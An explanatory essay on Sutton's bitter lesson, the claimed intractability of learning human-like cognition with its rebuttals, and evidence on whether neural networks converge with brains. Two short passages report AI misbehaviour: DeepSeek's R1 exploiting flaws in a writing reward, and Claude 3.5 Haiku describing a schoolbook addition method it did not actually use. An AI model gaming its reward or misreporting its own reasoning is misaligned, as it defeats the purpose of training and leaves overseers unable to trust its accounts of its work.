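In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the developers of temporal-difference learning, argued from the history of AI that breakthroughs come from search and learning, which can use ever more computation. Researchers find it satisfying to build their own knowledge into programs, and this helps at first, but in the long run it stops working and even gets in the way. Search and learning keep improving as computing gets cheaper, while the knowledge researchers built in stays the same.

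Sutton's examples come from four fields. In chess, a program using massive search beat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of specialists who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed a similar pattern two decades later. In the 1970s, statistical methods for recognising speech beat methods that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features that researchers considered important.

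Sutton wants programs that can make discoveries as we do, rather than programs that contain what we have already discovered. He thinks human knowledge helps for a while and then becomes a hindrance, but that the human ability to learn remains worth matching. AlphaGo Zero's victory over AlphaGo Master fits this view well. His example from vision is weaker, because he says modern networks use little more than convolution and certain kinds of invariance, and convolution was partly inspired by studies of the visual cortex.

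It is harder to say whether language models fit. They use enormous amounts of computation and contain few hand-written rules about grammar or meaning. But in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that they were also a way of putting in "lots of human knowledge". He wondered whether they would reach the limits of their data and lose out to systems that learn from experience.

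### The era of experience

Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had argued for such systems earlier that year in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They believed that the best human data was running out and that imitating people could not produce discoveries beyond human knowledge. They expected future systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, continuously over months or years instead of in short, separate conversations. These systems would act in the world through computers and instruments, and their rewards would come from measurable results rather than from a person's opinion of their answers. A health assistant's rewards, for example, might be based on the user's heart rate and hours of sleep. Future systems might also reason in ways that people don't.

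Silver and Sutton illustrate the danger of imitation with a thought experiment. A model that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits. One trained 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics, and would not have arrived at quantum mechanics by imitating Newtonians. To correct an error that everyone shares, a system has to make predictions and find that they fail when tested. The chess networks had the same limit, since a majority vote can't remove a mistake that most players make.

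They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics, as an early example. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated another hundred million by working with software that checks each step. This gave it far more experience than people could have provided. But mathematics is unusually suitable for this approach, because the checker is fast, uses little computing power and is practically never wrong.

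Most tasks have no such checker. DeepSeek's researchers could not find a reliable automatic reward for writing, so for that task they trained R1 on human-made examples and used preference-based rewards for only a few hundred steps. With more steps, the model began to exploit flaws in the reward instead of writing better. Patel raised another doubt in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this preparation would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do.

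In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026), who studies language processing, objects to applying the bitter lesson to language at all. She points out that Sutton was writing about the knowledge of researchers, which leaves out the knowledge in the training data. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, and the rules determine who won. But people have to write texts, and the quality of a text depends on why someone wrote it. In her view, text written by models doesn't solve the problem, because it can teach a model the form of a summary, but the facts still have to come from people.

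In her post for ICLR Blogposts, Rogers adds that learning from real experience has drawbacks that learning from games doesn't. If a company let its customer service chatbot learn by trial and error, its customers would suffer from the errors. She concludes that AI systems can't avoid depending on people wherever human knowledge is a large part of what they model.

Her argument is convincing for some subjects but not others. Whether a proof is valid or a bridge stands up doesn't depend on what people think, so a system can in principle learn about both from experience, and may learn things that nobody knows. But people decide what a French word means and what counts as a polite refusal in Osaka. A machine could learn these things by talking to people instead of reading what they have written, but it would still be learning from human behaviour.

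## The claim that human-like cognition cannot be learned from data

Sutton and Rogers disagree about how long AI will depend on human data, but neither doubts that a network can learn a great deal from it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that making a system with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". If they are right, better data and new learning methods will not be enough, because the task would still take an astronomical amount of time.

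They leave open the possibility that a machine could think. For the sake of argument, they accept that human cognition is a form of computation, which would mean that at least one program behaves as people do. They claim that nobody can find that program, or even a poor approximation of it, by learning from examples.

### Intractable problems

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the work grows as the input gets longer. For an input of n symbols, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps when n is 100, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. A chip that does 10^15 steps a second would take 40 million years to finish the second method, and each extra symbol would double the time. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

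The class P contains the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions they can check in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where checking a finished grid is easy but filling one in seems to require much trial and error. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, although nobody has proved it. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that they came to accept NP-hardness as a sufficient reason to call a problem intractable. Intractability describes the problem in general, however, and a method that is far too slow on some inputs may be fast on others.

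### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free, unbiased examples of human behaviour and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person did in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. Each situation is n digits long, and the pairs come from a probability distribution D. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that people might show in situation s.

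The AI-by-Learning problem is then as follows. Given a number K and a way to draw examples from D, find a program A, no longer than K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

K is the memory available for storing the program. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, so if people might show two of eight possible behaviours, it is 25%. The program has to beat this rate by ε(n), and the learning process has to produce such a program with probability δ(n). Both quantities can be tiny, because they only have to be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large enough. If d is 2 and n is 100, that is 1/10,000, so Ingenia would succeed if one training run in 10,000 produced a program that acted like a person 25.01% of the time.

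Van Rooij and colleagues make the task's requirements this weak because they want a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They reason that if even this version is intractable, the real one, with its messy data and higher standards, must be at least as hard. They also assume that every candidate program is fast, so the difficulty lies in finding the program rather than running it.

### The proof

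The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection to people. The solver gets a number k and a supply of examples (x, y), where x is a string of n digits and y is a single digit, 0 or 1. The solver also knows that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program no longer than k predicts y from x every time.
2. No program of that length is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

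The amount added to one half in the second case shrinks quickly as n grows. When n is 10,000 and c is 1/2, it is less than one in 10^30. The solver has to work out which case applies from the examples alone, which can be hard because examples that follow a perfect rule can look random to anyone who doesn't know the rule. The problem's intractability follows from a result that Shuichi Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022).

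Suppose someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, they could treat each x as a situation and each y as the human response to it, set K equal to k, and run the method. They would then test the resulting program on new examples. Because the method may work only occasionally, they would repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score. If one run in 100 succeeds, 1,000 runs have a 99.996% chance of including a success. A million new examples per test are plenty to distinguish a program that is right 51% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time.

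In the first case, a perfect program exists, so the method will almost certainly find one that beats chance. In the second, no program of the permitted length can score noticeably above chance, which is 50%. The score therefore shows which case applies, and the procedure takes polynomial time. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would also give a fast method for a problem believed to have none. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is intractable, and call this result the Ingenia theorem.

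The proof depends on the limit on the program's length, because a longer program might beat chance in the second case too, and the score would then no longer distinguish the cases. But even with more memory, Ingenia could not overcome every difficulty. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out that Leslie Valiant noted in 1984 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some functions cannot be learned in polynomial time. For example, a pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key, but without the key, no efficient learner can tell its outputs from coin tosses.

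### Decoys

According to van Rooij and colleagues, any training that ends in a realistic time must have failed to solve the problem. The resulting system is at best a "decoy", which can seem human in casual use but differs from people in an enormous number of situations. They apply this argument to language, reasoning and perception separately as well as to the whole mind, because each has to deal with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building a mind in pieces would not help, because if engineers could tractably make and combine all the pieces, making the whole would be tractable too.

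They are cognitive scientists and computer scientists who worry mainly that psychologists will mistake decoys for models of the mind, or use them to replace people in experiments. They want researchers to use the theory of computation to test ideas about cognition, and they reject "makeism", their name for the belief that building a mind is possible and would explain it.

Van Rooij and colleagues support the theorem by citing AI systems whose resemblance to people disappeared under stricter tests. But such failures are weak evidence, because a system only has to do slightly better than chance to meet the theorem's standard. A program that agrees with people on 60% of two-choice questions makes many mistakes but still passes easily. The chess network Maia-3 matched the human move more than half the time, while a random legal move would typically have matched about 3% of the time. Van Rooij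 and colleagues could answer that chess is a narrow game and that their result concerns situations of growing complexity. That is true, but it also means that a score on a fixed test can neither confirm nor refute the theorem. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly argues that complexity theory mostly describes how fully general solutions behave in the limit. An engineer can't tell from NP-hardness alone how long a situation has to be before learning becomes impractical.

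### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that D first means the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof can be any distribution that an efficient program can generate. The examples from Perfect-vs-Chance need not resemble anything a person has ever done. A method might learn human behaviour well and fail on those examples, in which case it couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. If AI-by-Learning instead requires a method that works for every such D, Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can go through. But the proof is then about learning arbitrary functions, some of which were already well known to be unlearnable.

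Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to different data. Nothing in the proof depends on D coming from people, so D could equally be ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same reasoning would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, although neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. For anyone who doubts that success, he offers a simpler task to which the proof would also apply, which is to sort images by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

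Van Rooij has stressed that D is not completely arbitrary, since an efficient process has to generate it. Guerzhoy replies that this constraint excludes far too little. An efficient process can produce strings of symbols that no person would write, or responses scrambled by a cryptographic function. Human behaviour has much more structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people respond to also have regularities.

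Guerzhoy also objects that "human-like" has no precise definition. The formula defines success exactly, but only in terms of B_s, the things people might do, which van Rooij and colleagues do not describe mathematically. To prove that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn, someone would have to describe it well enough to show that it contains a known hard problem, and nobody has such a description.

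A corrected proof would also have to account for the biases built into learning methods. Every method favours some patterns before it sees any data, and the patterns convolutional networks favour suit images. A result about arbitrary problems, like the No Free Lunch theorem, doesn't rule out that a method with suitable biases could solve a particular problem. Guerzhoy doesn't count this omission as an error in the existing proof. He accepts that people may never find the right biases for AGI, but says that, as far as he knows, nobody has proved that finding them is mathematically impossible.

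One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour must include functions that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that they can do this in their heads, because working memory is limited. They can do more with pen and paper, but then they write down intermediate steps, and data that included those steps might be much easier to learn from. If the data left out something essential, such as the secret key of a clerk who encrypts messages, no learner could predict what the clerk would write. But another person couldn't predict it either, so this failure wouldn't make a machine less human-like.

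### Hard problems with easy cases

The inputs a learner encounters matter, as a seating problem shows. Suppose a host has to seat 100 guests at three tables of any size so that no two enemies share a table. There are 3^100, or about 5×10^47, possible arrangements. The problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast for every guest list.

Now suppose that each pair of guests has a 50% chance of being enemies. Four mutual enemies can't be seated at three tables. A group of four contains six pairs, so the chance that they are all enemies is 1 in 64. There are about 3.9 million groups of four among 100 guests, and on average about 61,000 of them will be impossible to seat. A computer can check every group in seconds and will almost always find that no arrangement works. So although the problem is hard in the worst case, it is easy for typical guest lists of this kind.

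With only two tables, every guest list is easy. The host seats one guest, puts that guest's enemies at the other table, puts their enemies at the first, and continues until everyone is seated or two enemies end up at the same table. If some guests have no link to those already seated, the host starts again with one of them. Guerzhoy's own example is similar. Deciding whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true is NP-hard in general, but easy if each clause has only two terms. A proof that a general problem is NP-hard therefore doesn't show that a particular case of it is hard.

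The Ingenia theorem is also a worst-case result. It implies that every fast learning method fails on some distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues need to show that every fast method fails on one particular distribution, human behaviour. This can't be literally true if cognition is computation, as they assume, because a learner that happened to start with the right program would need no examples. The theorem leaves open the serious question of whether engineers can find a good enough starting point.

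In 2025 Hirahara and Nanashima proved that a general form of learning from past observations is feasible if NP problems are easy on average. Nobody has ruled out that these problems are easy on average but hard in the worst case. Few computer scientists expect this, since it would make secure encryption impossible. But cryptographers design ciphers to be unpredictable, whereas people have to be predictable enough to understand one another. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that advances in computing already provide most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP, while encryption remains unbroken.

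*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a range of arguments that language models face limits of this kind. Even the arguments that can be stated formally are far from proof, usually because cognitive science is not developed enough or because worst-case results don't cover the average case.

### Later statements of the claim

Van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. They write that the sun will die before machine learning creates AGI, and that careful tests, or even common-sense questions, can unmask the decoys. They treat the 2024 theorem as established and don't discuss Guerzhoy's objection. They do not appear to have published a reply to him elsewhere.

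The theorem is more cautious in an account of a talk by van Rooij, published in 2024 on Neerlandistiek, a Dutch site on language and literature. In this version, learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That claim is easier to defend, but engineers do make such assumptions, and choosing good ones is a large part of their work.

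The 2026 article also warns, independently of the theorem, that a system that predicted behaviour perfectly might still explain nothing about the mind. Guest and van Rooij compare AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict tides long before they could explain them, according to Radboud University, their employer. The warning is a good reason for psychologists to be careful with language models, but it doesn't show that such a system is impossible to build.

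### Imitation or all machine learning

The dispute depends on whether a result about arbitrary distributions also applies to human behaviour. Until someone justifies that step, the theorem does not show that human-like cognition cannot be learned from data.

If someone did justify it, the result would mean that no feasible amount of training on human examples could reproduce human behaviour in general, because a program succeeds at AI-by-Learning by doing what people might do in the same situation. It would not rule out a system that reached human-level results by other means. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned from winning and losing, and its moves did not have to be ones a person might play. Van Rooij and colleagues write "human-like or human-level" as if the theorem covered both, but their formula measures only whether behaviour is human-like.

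They could redefine B_s as the set of successful actions instead of human ones. The theorem would then also apply to some reinforcement learning, because in a task with two possible responses, a reward for the right one gives a learner the same information as a labelled example. But they would need a new argument that the problems people want machines to solve are as hard as the worst case. Without restrictions on D, the theorem applies to all efficient learners, including people if human cognition is an efficient computation. People can't solve Perfect-vs-Chance either, but they are still the standard example of general intelligence.

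## Whether capable AI systems grow more like the brain

A machine may come to resemble people without copying them, as AlphaGo Zero partly did in its choice of moves. Many researchers think neural networks also come to resemble brains internally, because the networks' activity often resembles brain recordings. How much this resemblance means depends on how researchers measure it.

### Predicting recordings from a network

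The usual method is regression. Researchers show a person or a monkey several hundred images and record the brain's responses, either from single neurons or with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. They give the same images to a network. Then they look for weights that turn the activity of its units, x₁, x₂, …, into the response of one neuron:

predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

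Researchers choose the regression weights using some of the images and test the predictions on the rest. The network's score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses. Tuckute and colleagues (2024) note that most comparisons of networks with primate brains, in vision, hearing and language, rely on this kind of linear regression. The Transmitter's *Trading places* presents Brain-Score, a project that ranks models by how well they predict neural responses, as a sign that neuroscience is becoming a predictive discipline.

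A high score shows that the network's activity contains information that helps predict the neuron's activity, but that information may not be what the researchers think it is. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models on recordings of people reading or hearing language. The best models predicted nearly all the variation in responses to sentences that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the data in 2024. Brain activity drifts slowly, so recordings made close together look alike whatever the person is reading. When the data were split randomly into training and test sets, a trivial feature that captured only how close together the recordings were made predicted brain activity better than the language models did. Sentence length and position were also enough to explain why untrained models with random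 weights had scored surprisingly well.

Mariya Toneva, who studies language in brains and machines, warns in an essay for The Transmitter that hidden correlations are most likely to mislead researchers when they study the parts of the brain they understand least. She recommends treating an AI model as a "model organism", like a laboratory mouse, because nobody designed its mechanisms and scientists have to discover them.

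Regression also ignores network units that don't help it predict neurons. If 100 of a network's 1,000 units behave like neurons and the other 900 do something no brain does, the network will predict the neurons about as well as one that has only the 100. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* describes how Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Canada checked for this by using recorded neurons to predict the networks' features. They used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other altered versions. Vision networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' features poorly. The researchers found no such imbalance when they compared one brain with another. Some of the unmatched features might correspond to neurons in areas that nobody recorded, but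 the features that did match were also better at predicting human behaviour.

### Comparing similarity tables

A brain region and a network have different numbers of parts, and no one knows which parts should correspond. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by measuring, within each system, how similar the responses to any two images are, and then comparing those similarities between the two systems.

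Two neurons might respond to a photograph of a cat by firing at 10 and 2 spikes a second, to one of a dog at 9 and 4, and to one of a car at 1 and 9. One simple measure of the distance between two images is the sum of the absolute differences in each neuron's response. Between the cat and the dog, it is |10 − 9| + |2 − 4| = 3. A network with three units might respond to the same photographs with (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) for the cat, (0.2, 0.6, 0.4) for the dog and (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) for the car. The same sum, taken over the three units, gives the distances between the images for the network.

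| Pair | Two neurons | Three-unit network | Greenness meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cat and car | 16 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Dog and car | 13 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The correlation between the neurons' column and the network's column is 0.997, so by this measure the two represent the images almost identically. The last column comes from a program that only measures how green a picture is. Its readings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 because both animals were standing on grass and the car was on a road. Their correlation with the neurons' column is 0.998, slightly higher than the network's, even though the program doesn't recognise anything in the pictures.

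Real experiments use many more images, which would expose a greenness meter, but no set of images varies everything. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) summarises a review by Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte on how very different models can appear to fit the same data equally well. As a remedy, the review discusses choosing "controversial" stimuli, for which the models make different predictions. In the example above, a photograph of a car on a lawn would be such a stimulus.

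### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that as networks improve, their representations become more alike, even if the networks have different designs and one learns from images while another learns from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms. According to the hypothesis, images and sentences are like shadows of the world, and networks are converging on a statistical model of that world.

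Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer solutions available than one that does a single task. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution. And training tends to favour simple solutions.

One test used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The researchers gave the images to vision networks and the captions to language models that had never been trained on images. For each image, they listed the ten other images that the vision network represented most similarly. They then listed the ten captions that the language model represented most similarly to that image's caption, and counted how many image-caption pairs appeared on both lists. The lists overlapped more for language models that were better at predicting text.

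Even the best pairs scored only 0.16, which means fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01 (10/1,023), so the match is well above chance. Huh and colleagues said they didn't know whether 0.16 reflected poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when the networks' responses are unrelated. One is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares complete similarity tables and gives 1 for a perfect match. If two networks, each with d units, produce only unrelated noise in response to n images, the uncorrected score is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 images, the score rises from about 0.09 for networks of 100 units to about 0.91 for networks of 10,000 units.

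Depth has a similar effect. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The more pairs they try, the higher the best score will be by luck alone.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which response belonged to which input, which destroys any real relation, and recalculating the score many times. A real score counts only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. When a study reports the best pair of layers, it must also repeat the search for that pair on each shuffled version. After this correction, most of the growth in the global measures disappeared. The networks still agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. For example, two networks may both place the dog nearest to the cat, but at different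 distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best match over many layers can remove the growth in CKA, and conclude that global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that held up after the correction and those that weakened differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast isn't simply between local and global.

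*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but finds no consensus about what the networks are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that this may overstate the evidence, because researchers who rely on the convergence hypothesis risk mistaking a chance correlation for a representation. To avoid this, it proposes examining what a pattern of activity does when the system performs a task.

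The agreement about neighbours seems real, if modest, but it is weak evidence for a single best way to represent the world. People decided what to photograph and what to write in the captions, so networks trained on this material may all be converging on human interests.

### Size, training and the brain

If capable networks converge on a representation of reality, and the brain has one too, the networks should become more like the brain as they improve. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that they supported this prediction. In a well-known 2023 study, Richard Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Alexander Huth used language models to predict the brain activity of three people listening to stories. The predictions improved by about 15% as the models grew from 125 million to 30 billion weights. The improvement was logarithmic, with each doubling in size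 adding about the same small amount.

Comparisons between existing models can't separate the effects of size, training and data, because large models usually have more of all three. In 2025 Joséphine Raugel and colleagues at Meta trained a family of vision networks, varying each factor separately, and found that all three affected how closely the networks resembled the human brain. The networks came to resemble the early visual areas first, and needed far more training to resemble later areas and the prefrontal cortex. They were transformers, which lack the convolution that engineers borrowed from the visual system, so the resemblance was not simply built in. The most brain-like networks had trained on ordinary photographs of things people see, rather than on satellite pictures or images of cells. AI systems may therefore need training data similar to human experience to become more like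 the brain.

Other studies found that the likeness to the brain stops growing. Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf compared over 600 vision networks trained under controlled conditions. As the networks got larger, their match with human behaviour kept improving, but their match with neurons in the primate visual system levelled off. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed language models of eight sizes through training. The models' likeness to the brain's language areas rose as they learned grammar and then levelled off, while their knowledge and reasoning continued to improve.

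In vision, the likeness may even decline as networks improve. In 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues studied how well neural networks predict activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. Earlier networks had predicted this activity better as they became more accurate at classifying photographs, but among newer networks, higher accuracy went with worse predictions. Maps of the neurons' activity showed that the networks relied on different parts of the image from those the neurons responded to, and the difference grew with accuracy. In a 2025 follow-up, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre reported across three benchmarks that likeness to primate vision was levelling off, and in some cases getting worse, as networks reached human or superhuman accuracy.

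These results conflict less than they seem to. The studies differ in species, recording method and type of network, and Raugel's group studied how one family of networks develops. Plausibly, any network has to detect edges, textures and objects to become competent, and the brain uses these too. Once a network can detect them, it can gain further accuracy from clues that people never notice.

How closely AI models match people also depends heavily on the test. iXBT's *Мозг различает смысл предложений лучше языковых моделей* (2026) describes an Australian experiment in which 30 people read 108 English sentences in a scanner. Some of the sentences used nearly the same words in different roles, such as "the operator brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the operator to the equipment". For these pairs, the transformers' similarity scores had a correlation of about −0.05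 with those from the brain's language areas. A hybrid model that explicitly encoded who did what had a weak positive correlation of about 0.07. Yet over all 5,778 pairs, most of which also differed in vocabulary, the transformers matched people's ratings of similarity better than the hybrid did.

GPT-4 also judged the difficult pairs better when asked directly than its internal representations would lead one to expect. It evidently had information about roles but stored it in a form that this kind of table didn't capture.

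### A workspace nobody designed

A shared organisation would be stronger evidence for convergence than shared representations, because two systems can represent cats and cars in the same way and still use the information differently. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and these compete to put information into a small shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in a language model that had not been designed to have one.

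How much of this resemblance is convergence depends on what training added. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers read, so a shared channel exists before training. The theory also requires a bottleneck that admits only a little information at a time. If training produces one, the model matches the theory much more closely, but it may have learned the bottleneck from human text rather than developing it independently.

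Workspace theory may also be wrong about brains. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of the theory and its rival, integrated information theory, which supporters of both had designed together. The results, from 256 participants, contradicted important predictions of both theories. A language model with a workspace would therefore resemble one contested description of the brain.

### Adding 36 and 59

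Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, found a less human pattern when it traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network arrives at a rough total of about 92. Another works out that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model combines the two results and answers 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

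The model had learned its explanation separately from its method. It could imitate the explanation because people have written it down many times. But text doesn't show how a writer adds two numbers in her head, so during training the model had to develop a procedure that worked in a transformer. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found another such procedure in three mid-sized language models. The models represented numbers as points on a helix, a kind of spiral, and added them in a way that resembles turning the hands of a clock.

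People also give mistaken accounts of their own thinking, so such mistakes don't show that a model is unlike a person. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. Models may also have some access to their own workings. Later in 2025, Lindsey inserted the activity pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

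The model's method of addition is better evidence against convergence. In Marr's terms, the model and a person solve the same computational problem with different algorithms. Even this difference is not absolute, because people doing mental arithmetic sometimes estimate the total and check the last digit.

### Whether human likeness makes a model better

If human-like representations were generally superior, making a network more human-like should improve its performance. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). They started with millions of human judgments about which of three images was the odd one out. People organise concepts at several levels, so that a dog is close to a wolf, further from a fish, and further still from a chair. Vision networks captured some of these levels poorly.

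The human decisions covered too few images to retrain a large network safely, so the researchers trained a "teacher" network to imitate the decisions and used it to label millions of new sets of three images. They then adjusted existing vision networks to match the teacher's output. The adjusted networks matched people's judgements more closely, including how unsure people were. They also did better on a range of practical tasks, such as learning a category from a few examples and recognising objects in unfamiliar kinds of picture.

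Whether making a network more human-like improves its performance depends on how researchers do it. Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2023 that a simple method harmed performance because it disturbed the fine distinctions a network had already learned. They got improvements only when they changed the overall arrangement of concepts and preserved the relations between closely similar ones. Human structure also suits these tasks because people invented the categories that the networks have to learn, so there is no reason to expect the same method to help a network that predicts protein shapes.

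Linsley's group found that networks can become more like the brain and more accurate at the same time. When they trained networks to rely on the parts of an image that people consider important, the networks better predicted the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, without the usual loss of accuracy. *Human brain data* reviews a growing number of studies in which training on brain recordings improved models' performance on tasks involving perception, meaning or decisions.

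In 2023, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths compared 491 vision networks and found a U-shaped relation between a network's similarity to people and how well it learned from a few examples. Networks that were very similar or very dissimilar to people learned well, while those in the middle did worst. The researchers concluded that likeness to people is often sufficient for learning from limited data but not necessary.

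### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by further training a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's language model Llama on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contained over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people, in tasks such as gambling, memory tests and simple games. Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data was not in its training better than the original Llama did, and in nearly every experiment better than models psychologists had designed for the task. It also predicted choices when the experiments' cover stories were changed, and in some new tasks. The further training made its internal activity a better predictor of human brain activity, although the training data included no brain recordings.

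That last result matters for the convergence claim because learning to choose like people made the model's activity more like theirs. But Centaur's critics doubt that it chooses as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory and found that it could recall as many as 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven. Asked to respond quickly, it gave reaction times of a millisecond, which no human nervous system could achieve. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some of the tasks or replaced them with misleading ones. In some cases Centaur still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the answers that didn't depend on understanding the task.

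These criticisms count against Centaur as a theory of the mind more than as a predictor. But its success doesn't show that human likeness makes a machine more capable, because Centaur, like the chess engine Maia, does well when it predicts a person's mistake.

### What a predictive model explains

Several teams now train networks directly on brain recordings. Meta's *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) introduced TRIBE v2, which uses over 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people to predict how a brain will respond to a film, a sound or a sentence. According to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts*, three of Meta's existing models process the video, sound and text, and a transformer then converts their output into predicted activity at 70,000 points in the brain. On one high-quality set of scans, the prediction correlated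 twice as strongly with the group's average response as a typical participant's scan did. Individual scans are noisy, so a prediction can match the average better than any one person's scan does. Accuracy was still rising as the developers added data.

*Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reported that such projects were attracting tens of millions of dollars and that neuroscientists were divided about them. Bing Brunton and Patrick Mineault, both critics of exaggerated claims about virtual flies, debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether a model that predicts brain activity will help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

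There is some reason for optimism. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a model of the mouse visual cortex that learned from the neural activity of mice watching natural videos. The model then predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns, and needed little extra training for a new mouse. It also predicted cells' anatomical types and connections, so it had learned something about the brain's structure from its activity. An essay in The Transmitter argues that because such models work across animals, different brains must share "characters" and "grammatical rules" of neural activity.

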